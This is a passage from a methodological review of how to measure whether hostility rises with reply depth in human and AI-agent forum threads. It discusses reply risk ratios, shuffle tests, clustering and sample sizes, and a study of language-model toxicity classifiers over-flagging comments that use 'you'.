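The way researchers collect threads can have the same effect. In one collection of Wikipedia discussions in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the human labels give a within-thread slope of 7.27 points per level, but half of the conversations end at a personal attack by design. Gathering agent forum threads because they contain a notorious reply would cause the same problem. Researchers should therefore report both slopes, along with the shares of hostile and non-hostile comments that received a reply. If hostile comments receive replies far less often, a positive within-thread slope may only reflect where the threads stopped.

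### From parent to reply

The reply risk ratio uses pairs of comments instead of positions:

reply risk ratio = (hostile share among replies to hostile parents) / (hostile share among replies to other parents)

*Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (Shankaran and Sharma, 2024) covers the top 100 posts from each of eight Reddit communities, with more than a million comments. Of the replies to toxic parents, 27.9% were toxic, compared with 19.3% of the replies to other parents, a ratio of 1.45. Both percentages are worth reporting, because the ratio's maximum depends on how common hostility is. If 60% of the replies to harmless parents were hostile, the ratio would be only 1.67 even if every reply to a hostile parent were hostile.

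The ratio can be above 1 even if parents don't influence their replies. Suppose half of a forum's replies are in calm threads, where 5% of comments are hostile regardless of what they answer, and half are in heated threads, where 25% are. Hostile parents are mostly in heated threads, so 21.7% of their replies are hostile, compared with 13.8% of the replies to other parents. The ratio is 1.57, higher than the one on Reddit. Shankaran and Sharma's communities also differ in their customs. Their two groups add up to 1,102,700 pairs, nearly the whole collection, so they seem to include r/RoastMe, whose members post photos of themselves and ask to be insulted.

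Comparing replies only with others under the same news article removes part of the problem. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, differences between articles accounted for 36% of the logarithm of the ratio, and removing them lowers the ratio from 2.39 to about 1.75. The association is still clear, but this comparison doesn't account for differences between threads under the same article, some of which can be calm and others heated.

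Even a ratio calculated within threads would not by itself show whether hostile comments cause hostile replies. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) considers three reasons why connected individuals behave alike: one influences the other, similar individuals form ties (homophily), or each individual's own traits determine its behaviour. It shows that observational data generally cannot separate these without strong assumptions about the process or about how well the researcher has measured the relevant traits. On a forum, an agent with a combative identity file may seek out combative comments to answer. Thread fixed effects cannot remove this selection because it happens within the thread. An experiment that swaps the parent comment and regenerates the reply can remove it, because the experimenter chooses the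 parent.

### The "toxic accumulation" score

Shankaran and Sharma also gave each comment a score for the toxicity of the whole branch that grows from it. They call it toxic accumulation (TA) and calculate it from the bottom of the tree upwards:

TA of a comment = (its own toxicity + the sum of its direct replies' TA) / (number of direct replies + 1)

For a comment with no replies, TA equals the comment's own toxicity. A comment with a toxicity of 0.9 and a single unanswered reply of 0.1 has a TA of 0.5, and swapping the two values gives the same result. TA is therefore the same whether an attack got a calm answer or a calm comment provoked an attack. It also depends on the shape of the tree, since each further level divides a reply's contribution again.

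Across the dataset, a comment's toxicity correlated at 0.64 with its TA, and Shankaran and Sharma conclude that toxic comments strongly affect the tone of what follows. They excluded comments without replies, whose toxicity and TA are identical and which would have raised the correlation to 0.9. But each remaining comment's toxicity still counts toward its own TA. If every comment had one unanswered reply with an unrelated toxicity score, the correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. With two such replies, it would be 0.58. The observed 0.64 lies between these values, so it is not evidence that toxic comments draw toxic replies.

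Their regression is more informative because it treats each comment separately. A reply's toxicity was about 0.13 higher on average when its parent's toxicity was higher by 1, and 0.07 higher when its grandparent's was. The grandparent result may not reflect influence either, since in an exchange between two people the grandparent is the replier's own previous comment. For agent forums, a safer subtree score would average the hostility of a comment's descendants and exclude the comment itself.

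### Shuffle tests and the simulated Voat forum

A shuffle test shows what value a statistic would have without one particular connection in the data. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) describes an early version by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues from 2008. Their test measures how strongly the behaviour of connected people is correlated, then repeatedly shuffles the order of events and measures again. Shuffling removes any effect of earlier events on later ones, so any remaining correlation must have another cause.

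The choice of what to shuffle determines what a test can detect. In the example with calm and heated threads, shuffling the hostile labels across the whole forum would give slopes close to zero, so the observed 9 points per level would look highly significant. Shuffling them only within each thread would keep the heated threads heated, so the shuffled slopes would also be about 9, correctly suggesting that hostility did not grow with depth inside the threads.

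In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues used a shuffle test on threads written entirely by agents. They simulated v/technology, a technology forum on the defunct Reddit-like site Voat, in 30 independent runs of 30 days each. Every run started with 50 agents, and agents joined and left each day. All of them used Dolphin Mistral 24B, a language model without the usual safety training, and each had a persona with an age, an education, a right-of-centre political leaning, interests and one of three levels of toxicity. The agents could share links from a fixed list of 1,000 taken from the real forum. They had no memory, and an agent opening a thread received at most three earlier items from it.

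For comparison, Tomašević and colleagues took human posts from 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean scores with 99% confidence intervals.

| | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 0.116 (0.107 to 0.124) | 0.031 (0.027 to 0.035) |
| Comments | 0.161 (0.151 to 0.170) | 0.189 (0.173 to 0.205) |
| All texts | 0.143 (0.135 to 0.151) | 0.119 (0.108 to 0.129) |

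The simulated forum was more toxic than Voat overall, but only because its posts were almost four times as toxic. Its comments were less toxic than Voat's. Comments were more toxic than posts on both forums, by a factor of 1.4 in the simulation and about 6 on Voat.

Tomašević and colleagues conclude that there was no sign of escalation within threads in the simulation, although toxicity had a rank correlation of 0.122 with depth. They shuffled the depths many times, and 95% of the shuffled correlations were between 0.121 and 0.127. They must have kept posts at depth 0 and shuffled only among comments, because shuffling across all texts would have centred this range on zero. The difference between posts and comments was therefore enough to produce the whole correlation. Their p-value of 0.896 apparently means that about nine in ten shuffles gave a correlation at least as high as the real one,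 so deeper comments were, if anything, slightly less toxic.

This is good evidence against reading the 0.122 as escalation, but weaker evidence that escalation was absent. The average thread had only about 2.5 texts, including the post, so there were few deep comments to test. Tomašević and colleagues also report no slope among comments with a confidence interval, which would show how large a rise their data could exclude. The agents had no memory and only three items of context, so they had little opportunity to build a quarrel. In exchanges between two agents, the similarity in wording between messages faded over the first three turns and then levelled off, as one would expect from that limit.

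A significant shuffle test also doesn't show that a rise is large. Avalle and colleagues shuffled the toxicity labels in their data and found that the real rise with thread size was at least two standard deviations above the shuffled slopes in almost every dataset. *"You" Is Not Toxic* repeats this test on the news comments. Across 270,967 threads, human-labelled toxicity rose by 0.15 percentage points per doubling of thread size, which was 6.7 standard deviations above the shuffled mean. In a sample of about 5% of those threads, the rise was 0.08 points and only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. Both rises are a fraction of a percentage point, but only the one from the larger set can be distinguished from chance.

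### How many replies a study needs

Hostile comments are usually rare, so a study needs many replies to detect a change in their share. To compare a share p₁ at one depth with a share p₂ at another, the number of independent replies needed at each depth is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 3%, a study needs 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 replies at each depth.

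Replies in the same thread are not independent, however. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are, as the share of the total variation that lies between threads. In the example with calm and heated threads it is about 0.08. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for groups of m members, which multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

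design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 replies per thread and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the required sample rises from 3,800 to about 11,000 replies at each depth. According to the same guide, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.2, although forum threads may differ from the classes of students it covers.

The figure of 11,000 applies when the shallow and the deep replies come from different threads. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a more general formula for medical studies that compare two groups of patients across several hospitals:

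design effect = 1 + (S − 1) × ρ

S measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the hospitals. If every hospital treats only one group and all are the same size, S equals m and the formula reduces to the standard one. If the ratio of the two groups is the same in every hospital, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ, so clustering reduces the required sample. Each hospital serves as its own control, as a thread does in the within-thread slope. Vierron and Giraudeau assumed a continuous outcome, so the numbers below are approximate for hostile and non-hostile labels.

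| Intraclass correlation | Replies per depth, different threads | Replies per depth, both depths equally common in every thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 0.01 | 4,500 | 3,800 |
| 0.1 | 11,100 | 3,400 |
| 0.2 | 18,300 | 3,100 |

Real forums fall between the two columns, because deep threads also contain shallow replies, but most shallow replies are in threads that never get deep. The limiting factor is the number of deep replies. With a practically unlimited number of shallow replies, about 2,300 independent deep replies would be enough to tell a rate of 2% from one of 3%. Dube and colleagues' Moltbook collection has only about that many replies at depth 3 or beyond, and they are certainly not independent.

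A study can have enough data to detect an association between parents and replies but too little to determine whether hostility rises or falls with depth, because small slopes take far more data to detect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* drew repeated samples of the news comments to estimate how often a study would detect the human-labelled fall of 0.12 points per level. The fall was significant in 20% of samples of 10,000 comments and 48% of samples of 100,000. The reply risk ratio was significantly different from 1 in every sample of 10,000.

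### Clustering by thread and by agent

The same agent may write hundreds of replies in different threads, and these will resemble each other because they come from the same model and identity file. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) warns that ignoring such dependence is most harmful when clusters are large, even if the correlation within them is tiny. For example, if an agent writes 1,000 replies with an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11 and the replies carry roughly as much information as 91 independent ones, while 1,000 identical replies from a spam bot carry about as much as one.

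Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 39.5% of Moltbook threads with comments, one agent other than the post's author had written more than half of the comments. This is partly because the threads are small, and a thread whose only comment comes from another agent counts automatically. But a thread with 20 replies may still contain the output of only two or three agents.

Cluster-robust standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assume that different clusters are independent. They are still needed with thread fixed effects. Giving each thread its own baseline removes the similarity that all its comments share equally, but neighbours in the same chain may still resemble each other more than comments from distant branches. Clustering only by thread also ignores correlation between comments that the same agent posts in different threads. Two-way clustering accounts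 for correlation within threads and within agents. It adds the variance from clustering by thread to the variance from clustering by agent, then subtracts the variance from clustering by each combination of thread and agent, which would otherwise be counted twice.

These methods work poorly with few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the usual tests may then find significant effects far too often, and they recommend checking the results with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly generating new samples from the data. In its simplest form for clustered data, the researcher repeatedly draws whole threads at random with replacement, recalculates the slope each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the slopes.

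Simulations allow a cleaner solution because researchers can treat each run as one independent observation, but this usually leaves a small sample. Tomašević and colleagues calculated that 30 runs and 30 periods of the real forum gave them 80% power, at the 1% significance level, only for differences of at least 0.91 standard deviations. For mean toxicity, that is about 0.017 on the 0-to-1 scale.

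### A recommended analysis

Researchers should decide which label counts as hostile, and where to cap depth, before they see any results. Once they have removed near-identical texts, the main analysis can use a single regression that separates the step from post to comment from any change further down:

y = thread baseline + A × (1 for a comment, 0 for a post) + B × (depth − 1 for a comment, 0 for a post) + error

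A is the difference in hostility between posts and direct comments, and B is the change per level from depth 1 onwards. Flat threads help to estimate A but not B. In the simulated technology forum, A would be about 0.045 on the toxicity scale and B close to zero, but a single slope fitted through all depths would combine the two and make hostility appear to escalate. A may be large for reasons unrelated to conflict, such as posts sharing links while comments express opinions, so only B helps to show whether threads become more hostile as replies accumulate.

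B needs a few checks:

- Fit the regression without thread baselines too. A large gap between the two results means that different threads reach different depths, or that hostile comments tend to end a thread.
- Add a baseline for each agent. B then comes from comparing the same agent's replies at different depths, so it can't rise merely because more hostile agents write the deep replies.
- Shuffle the labels among the comments of each thread, leaving the posts alone, and compare the real B with the shuffled values.

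The reply risk ratio should also come from comparisons within threads, and its reference value should come from the same shuffles, not be set at 1. In a thread with only one hostile comment, a hostile parent can never have a hostile reply, so small threads push the ratio below 1 even when parents have no influence. *"You" Is Not Toxic* makes this correction for articles by subtracting the value from shuffled labels.

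The main result should be B in percentage points per level, with a 95% interval that allows for clustering by thread and agent, reported with the hostile share and number of comments at each depth. An estimate of 0.2 with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7 would make a substantial rise unlikely. The same estimate with an interval from −4.0 to 4.4 would also be "not significant", but it would be compatible with the hostile share rising from 5% at depth 1 to 18% at depth 4.

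## Classifier errors that change with reply depth

The statistics so far assume that the labels are right. Millions of comments are too many to label by hand, so most labels come from a classifier, which may make more mistakes deeper in a thread. Checking for this is especially important now because the most common tool for measuring toxicity will soon be unavailable, and language models are replacing it.

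### From Perspective to language models

Perspective API, which Hashemi and Macy used on Chirper.ai, is a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February and will not help existing users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

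Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that it was never a very stable standard. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. This could make toxicity appear to rise after the post, because Perspective misses abuse beyond the limit in a long post but scores a short reply in full. From January, nobody will be able to rescore the Chirper.ai texts with Perspective to check for such problems.

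Researchers can replace Perspective with a trained classifier or a prompted language model. A trained classifier is a fairly small model trained on human-labelled examples to output a score. The most used open one, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. A language model is instead given a prompt with a definition and a question. This makes it attractive for agent forums, because a researcher can ask about contempt or stance toward humans, which Perspective never measured. Hartmann and colleagues recommend choosing models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, publishing the prompts, and using human labels where possible.

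### The test on 1.25 million news comments

Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested both kinds of replacement in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026), the source of the news-comment figures in the previous section. The comments come from Civil Comments, a platform that news sites used. Usually four people rated each comment, without seeing its parent. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. The top comment of a thread is at depth 0.

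The study gave seven language models the raters' question, with the same four possible answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open models Qwen, Gemma, OLMo-2, Granite and Llama. The study also ran seven trained classifiers at two thresholds each, for 14 classifier settings. One was the classifier's usual threshold, and the other was a "matched" threshold, at which it flags as many comments as the raters called toxic. Haiku, Qwen and the trained classifiers labelled all 1.25 million comments, and the other five language models labelled a 5% sample of 60,668.

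The table gives some of the results for the full set. IMSYPP is a hate-speech classifier trained on YouTube comments. Detoxify-unbiased was trained on labels from this same archive, which gave it an advantage.

| Labels from | Comments flagged | Kappa | Depth slope | Rise per doubling of thread size | Reply risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 7.6% | | −0.12 | +0.15 | 2.39 |
| Haiku | 22.3% | 0.25 | +0.93 | +1.93 | 1.80 |
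| Qwen, matched | 7.5% | 0.22 | −0.04 | +0.24 | 1.80 |
| Detoxify, usual threshold | 3.8% | 0.44 | −0.04 | +0.06 | 3.44 |
| Detoxify, matched | 7.6% | 0.50 | +0.01 | +0.22 | 2.70 |
| Detoxify-unbiased, matched | 7.6% | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.09 | 2.65 |
| IMSYPP, usual threshold | 37.3% | 0.20 | −0.81 | +0.35 | 1.72 |

Toxicity fell slightly with depth in the raters' labels but rose in Haiku's, by 0.93 percentage points per level, or 4.7 points from the top comment to the fifth reply level. Sonnet's labels rose faster, by 1.24 points per level on the 5% sample, where the raters' labels fell by 0.16. Most of the trained classifiers had slopes much closer to the raters', but IMSYPP's showed a far steeper fall.

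The controls in the previous section do not remove this error. With thread fixed effects, Haiku's labels still gave a slope of +0.50, compared with −0.18 for the raters' labels. A baseline for each author would probably not remove it either, if the classifier also makes more mistakes on an author's deep replies than on their shallow ones. More data does not help. Yue and Vance repeatedly sampled comments and tested whether toxicity rose significantly, fell significantly or did neither. With 10,000 comments, Haiku's labels and the raters' labels gave different answers in 70% of samples. With 100,000 comments, they gave different answers in every sample and opposite answers in 48%.

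### The word "you"

Most of the false rise comes from language models flagging harmless comments that contain second-person words. The more of these words a harmless comment contained, the more often the models flagged it. For example, Haiku flagged the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

| Share of non-toxic comments flagged | No "you" | Four or more |
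|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, matched | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Top comments often address nobody in particular, while deep replies usually address the commenter they answer. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of top comments contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of replies at depth 6 or more. A classifier that is more likely to flag comments containing "you" will therefore flag a larger share of deep replies. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false positives no longer rose with depth.

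That comparison can't prove that the word "you" itself causes the error, because comments with it also have more questions and disagreements. So they used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 second-person comments of the 5% sample, and had both Claude models label the original and edited comments. The edit removed 67% of Haiku's error in the depth slope and 73% of Sonnet's. Within threads, it removed all of Haiku's error.

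A smaller experiment used comments that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic. Rewriting "you" by a fixed rule lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5% on replies at depth 2 or more, but only from 22.7% to 19.9% on top comments, so the two rates became nearly equal. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. Because the fixed rule sometimes produces clumsy grammar, Sonnet also paraphrased the comments with and without "you", and the results were similar.

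The language models may detect some rudeness that the raters missed, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. For example, none of the raters called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, although many readers would call it an insult. Yet Haiku stopped flagging the sentence when "you" was changed to "they", which hardly makes it kinder. The pattern is also just as strong among comments for which no rater chose toxic or any specific kind of abuse. Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those that used it four or more times.

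A stricter reading of the human votes doesn't produce the rise either. When Yue and Vance flagged the 22.3% of comments with the largest shares of toxic votes, as many as Haiku flags, the slope was −0.07. A few signs of trouble did increase with depth among the non-toxic comments. For example, the share that the platform's moderators had rejected rose by 0.25 points per level, but Haiku's false positives rose by 1.02. Haiku may therefore be right about some individual comments, but the raters' judgments do not support most of the trend it reports. (No human judged the edited comments, so the rewriting experiments assume that changing the pronoun left the true label unchanged.)

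### Showing the parent, and better prompts

Showing Haiku the parent comment, so that it could tell that "you" is part of an ordinary reply, increased the error in its slope among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Sonnet's error hardly changed. People who saw the parent also labeled 9,903 of the replies. They called only 1.2% of these toxic, and the slope of their labels was −0.13. Haiku's slope on the same replies, with the parent shown, was +1.92.

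Among replies where either the reply or its parent used "you", rewriting the word in both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's error. With the parent shown, Haiku apparently also reacts to other features of a back-and-forth exchange. Human coders should still read the parent, as the codebook above recommends, but a language model may not use that context in the same way.

Prompts that researchers might expect to improve the labels also made the results worse. The table shows Haiku's agreement with the raters on the 5% sample and the error in its depth slope.

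| Prompt | Kappa | Error in depth slope |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.25 | +1.24 |
| Adds that addressing someone is not by itself toxic | 0.25 | +1.50 |
| Adds 8 labelled examples | 0.27 | +1.53 |
| Adds 16 labelled examples | 0.24 | +1.58 |
| Lets the model reason at length before answering | 0.23 | +2.07 |
| Asks for a score from 0 to 100, with a matched threshold | 0.31 | +0.39 |

Of the first, third, fourth and fifth prompts, a careful researcher would choose the one with 8 examples because it agrees best with the raters, even though it gives a larger error than the original question. The numerical score reduced the error most, but the false rise was still more than twice as large as the real fall.

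The five open models did better on this measure. At matched thresholds, four of them had errors between +0.18 and +0.26, and Gemma's was indistinguishable from zero. All seven language models still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Detoxify's ratio was almost as high, but it made so few false positives that second-person words added only about 3 percentage points to its false positive rate, compared with about 17 for Haiku. The number of extra false positives determines how far the slope moves, so a large ratio can have little effect on it.

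### Splitting the error into three parts

Yue and Vance also derived a formula that shows which classifier errors affect the depth slope. The slope is a weighted sum of the labels. A comment's weight is positive if the comment is deeper than average and negative if it is shallower, and the weights sum to zero. Let w be a comment's weight and F the classifier's label, 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Let t and f be the shares of hostile and harmless comments, respectively, that the classifier flags.

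For a hostile comment, F can be written as t + (F − t), and for a harmless one as f + (F − f). The classifier's slope, Σ wF, then becomes:

t × Σ(hostile) w + f × Σ(harmless) w + Σ(hostile) w(F − t) + Σ(harmless) w(F − f)

The weights of the hostile comments add up to the true slope, because their labels are 1 and all other labels are 0. Since all the weights together add up to zero, the weights of the harmless comments add up to minus the true slope. Subtracting the true slope from the classifier's slope therefore gives:

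error = (t − f − 1) × true slope + Σ(harmless) w(F − f) + Σ(hostile) w(F − t)

The first term is the effect of mistakes that are equally common at every depth. These mistakes shrink the true slope towards zero, but they can't create a rise where there is none or reverse a trend as long as t is larger than f. The second term is positive when false positives become more common with depth. The third is positive when the classifier catches a larger share of the hostile comments at greater depths. For Haiku, the three terms are about +0.06, +0.94 and +0.04, so false positives that increase with depth account for 90% of the error.

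In a hypothetical example from the study, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and each depth is equally common. The classifier finds 80% of the toxic comments at each depth. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at depth 0, and this rate rises by one percentage point per level to 11% at depth 6.

| Depth | Correct flags, share of all comments | False flags, share of all comments | Total flagged |
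|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 8% | 9.9% | 17.9% |

The flagged share rises by 0.9 points per level, although the true slope is zero. This error comes entirely from the second term, because the first term is a multiple of the true slope and is therefore zero, and the classifier detects toxic comments equally well at every depth.

An ordinary validation, which pools all depths, would look acceptable. The classifier flags 15.2% of comments and agrees with the human labels on 90.8%. Chance would give 77.8% agreement, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.778) / (1 − 0.778), or 0.58. That is more than twice Haiku's kappa on the news comments.

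The textbook correction for known error rates divides the classifier's slope by t − f, which here is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. This increases the false rise from 0.9 to 1.25 points per level, because the division undoes the shrinking in the first term but enlarges the other two. The correction more than doubles the rise in Haiku's labels on the news comments, to 2.02 points.

On the news comments, even a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 and a matched threshold could in principle produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65, depending on where its few mistakes fall. Those limits are extreme cases. In practice, classifiers with higher kappas usually had smaller errors, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or made one significant where the human labels showed none. Still, anyone validating a classifier to support a depth slope has to report its error rates at each depth.

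### Thread size and replies to toxic comments

The same tendency made Haiku exaggerate the rise in toxicity with thread size by a factor of almost 13, because deeper exchanges make threads longer. Some of the exaggeration comes from Haiku's high flag rate, since comments on which raters disagree are more common in long threads. Counting the 22.3% of comments with the most toxic votes as toxic gives a rise of 0.71 points per doubling of thread size, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary human labels and 1.93 for Haiku.

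Thresholds can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Avalle and colleagues checked their Perspective results with Detoxify and IMSYPP. Yue and Vance ran these two classifiers on the news comments at their usual thresholds and found that toxicity rose by 0.15 points per doubling of an article's comment section with Detoxify and by 1.58 with IMSYPP. At matched thresholds, the rises were 0.32 and 0.34, close to the raters' 0.32.

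A different problem affects the reply risk ratio, which falls as the flag rate rises. The human votes give a ratio of 2.39 and Haiku's labels give 1.80, but Haiku flags more comments. When the human votes flag as many comments as Haiku does, their ratio drops to 1.60, so Haiku's labels show the stronger association between parent and reply at an equal flag rate. Using one rater per comment also lowers the human ratio, to 1.63, because random disagreement weakens any association. Ratios of 1.8 for agents and 2.4 for humans therefore can't show in which group hostility is more contagious, unless the same method labelled both groups at similar flag rates.

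Showing a language model the parent comment is especially risky for this statistic. On the subset with two sets of human labels, the human raters' ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when they could see the parent. Haiku's fell from 1.46 to 1.24, and Qwen's fell from 1.70 to 0.98, where 1 means no association. This may be a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks milder beside a toxic parent. On the full set, Qwen flagged 27% of the toxic replies to civil comments but only 17% of the toxic replies to toxic ones. A researcher who gave a language model whole exchanges from an agent forum could conclude that hostility doesn't spread when human readers would find that it does.

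### Does this carry over to agents' writing?

Haiku shows the same pattern outside news sites. Yue and Vance tested it on four collections of threads, two from Reddit, one from the social network Gab, and one from Wikipedia's talk pages. For each collection, they asked Haiku about the kind of abuse that the collection's human raters had labelled. Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than other harmless comments.

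On most of these forums, that effect was too small to produce a false rise. False positives increased with depth on Gab but decreased in both Reddit collections, where other mistakes outweighed the effect of "you". More often, classifiers understated real trends. Human labels showed a significant within-thread rise in four of the collections, and Yue and Vance tested 62 combinations of classifier and collection on these four without showing the classifier the parent. All 62 understated the rise, and five showed a fall instead. A flat curve from an unchecked classifier is therefore weak evidence that hostility on an agent forum doesn't grow with depth.

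The collection closest to agents' writing contains 78,874 messages from conversations between people and chatbots. Haiku flagged harmless messages containing "you" no more often than other harmless messages in this collection. "You" was also about as common early in the conversations as later, so a higher error rate on those messages would hardly have affected the slope. This is encouraging, but Moltbook may differ because half of these messages came from humans, and because a private chat has only one person to address, while "you" on a forum can single someone out.

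The word "you" can create a false rise in hostility on an agent forum only if the classifier overreacts to it and agents use it more in deeper replies. The second condition is easy to check because counting words needs no labels. Without that count I can only guess, but posts usually address everyone and direct comments often address the post's author, so the largest jump in the use of "you" may come between depth 0 and depth 1. If so, the bias would mainly inflate A, the step from posts to comments in the regression recommended earlier, and affect B much less.

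Other features of agents' writing could have the same effect, such as the hedging style that Dube and colleagues' classifier mistook for fear, or the talk of instructions and obedience that caused problems for 10a Labs' "manipulative" label. Researchers can count these by depth too, but they can't list every trigger in advance, so they also need human labels.

Few studies have compared classifiers with human judgments of agents' posts. Ben chaabane and colleagues checked four sentiment models against 300 Moltbook texts with agreed human labels:

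| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| CardiffNLP Twitter-RoBERTa | 84.0% | 0.76 |
| CardiffNLP Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa | 62.3% | 0.43 |
| clapAI ModernBERT | 56.0% | 0.34 |
| tabularisai multilingual BERT | 39.0% | 0.11 |

All four are ready-made models for the same task, but choosing one without checking it would be risky. They sensibly used the best one to analyze sentiment in replies, but its kappa covers all texts together. Only 4.3% of the texts in their archive are "later replies", as opposed to first replies. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about 13 of them, far too few to show whether the errors change deeper in a thread.

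The toxicity checks cover even less of a thread. Jiang and colleagues and 10a Labs had people review only posts, so neither check measures classifier errors on replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues say two people annotated a set of 44,376 Moltbook posts, but in the study by Jiang and colleagues, which has the same number of posts, a language model did most of the labelling. Anyone who reuses labels from an agent forum should find out which ones came from people.

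### An audit with human labels

Researchers can detect and correct errors of this kind by having people label a sample of the comments:

1. Fix the classifier's version, prompt and threshold, and decide whether it sees the parent.
2. Group the comments by depth and draw a random sample from each group, including comments that the classifier did not flag. Record each comment's probability of selection.
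3. Have raters label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers.
4. At each depth, calculate the share of harmless comments that the classifier flagged and the share of hostile comments that it caught.
5. Use the differences between the human labels and the classifier's labels to correct the slope.

The number of labels needed for the fourth step depends on how much the error rate changes with depth. In the example with false positive rates of 5% at depth 0 and 11% at depth 6, the sample-size formula from the previous section gives about 320 harmless comments at each depth. But most agent threads are much shallower than depth 6, and distinguishing a false positive rate of 6% at depth 1 from 8% at depth 3 takes about 2,550 harmless comments at each depth.

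For the fifth step, suppose the classifier flags 12% of all comments at depth 1 and 18% at depth 3, a slope of 3 percentage points per level. Raters label 400 randomly chosen comments at each depth.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all comments | 12% | 18% |
| Classifier, labelled sample | 13% | 19% |
| Raters, labelled sample | 10% | 9% |
| Correction (raters minus classifier) | −3 points | −10 points |
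| Corrected share | 9% | 8% |

The corrected slope is −0.5 points per level. If the classifier and the raters disagree on 8% of the sample at depth 1 and 14% at depth 3, the 95% interval runs from about −2.7 to 1.7. That excludes the classifier's rise of 3 points, but not a rise of 1.5. The human labels alone would give a slightly narrower interval, because this classifier is wrong too often for its raw flags to add useful information.

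Yue and Vance designed a method called Threadsafe that gets more information from the same number of labels. It first uses 10% of the labels on a pilot sample. It then fits a simple statistical model that predicts the human label from the classifier's score, the scores of other inexpensive classifiers, and the comment's position in the conversation. Threadsafe uses the remaining labels in four rounds and refits the model after each one.

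The chance of selecting a comment grows with the size of its weight w in the slope and with the model's uncertainty about it. If p is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic, the best selection probability is proportional to |w| × √(p(1 − p)). For example, a comment four levels from the average depth with a p of 0.5 is about 14 times as likely to be selected as one that is one level away with a p of 0.02. Threadsafe also selects a small share of comments at random, so that no part of the forum goes unchecked if the model is bad.

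The final estimate combines the predictions for all comments with a correction from the labelled ones. In simplified form, with π for a comment's probability of selection and y for its human label:

slope = Σ(all comments) w × p + Σ(labelled comments) w × (y − p) / π

Dividing by π makes each labelled comment represent similar unlabelled ones, so the correction for a comment with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts 20 times. On average, these corrections exactly cancel the classifier's errors, even if the classifier is useless or designed to mislead, so a poor classifier only makes the interval wider.

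In simulations on collections where every comment already had a human label, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.9% of audits with 1,000 to 8,000 labels. A common shortcut uses a random sample to turn the classifier's scores into probabilities, then treats those probabilities as if they were labels. On the same task, its intervals contained the true value in 21% of audits with 250 labels and only 5% with 8,000, because the extra labels narrowed the interval around a wrong estimate.

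On the news comments, the typical 95% interval for the depth slope had these widths:

| Human labels | Margin of error, points per level |
|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

With 1,000 labels, an interval around the true slope of −0.12 excludes Haiku's slope of +0.93, but even 8,000 labels are not enough to distinguish the true slope's slight fall from no change. The reply risk ratio needs more labels because raters have to label both the parent and the reply. Detecting a classifier's error in that ratio typically took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and in 6 of 14 cases 16,000 were not enough.

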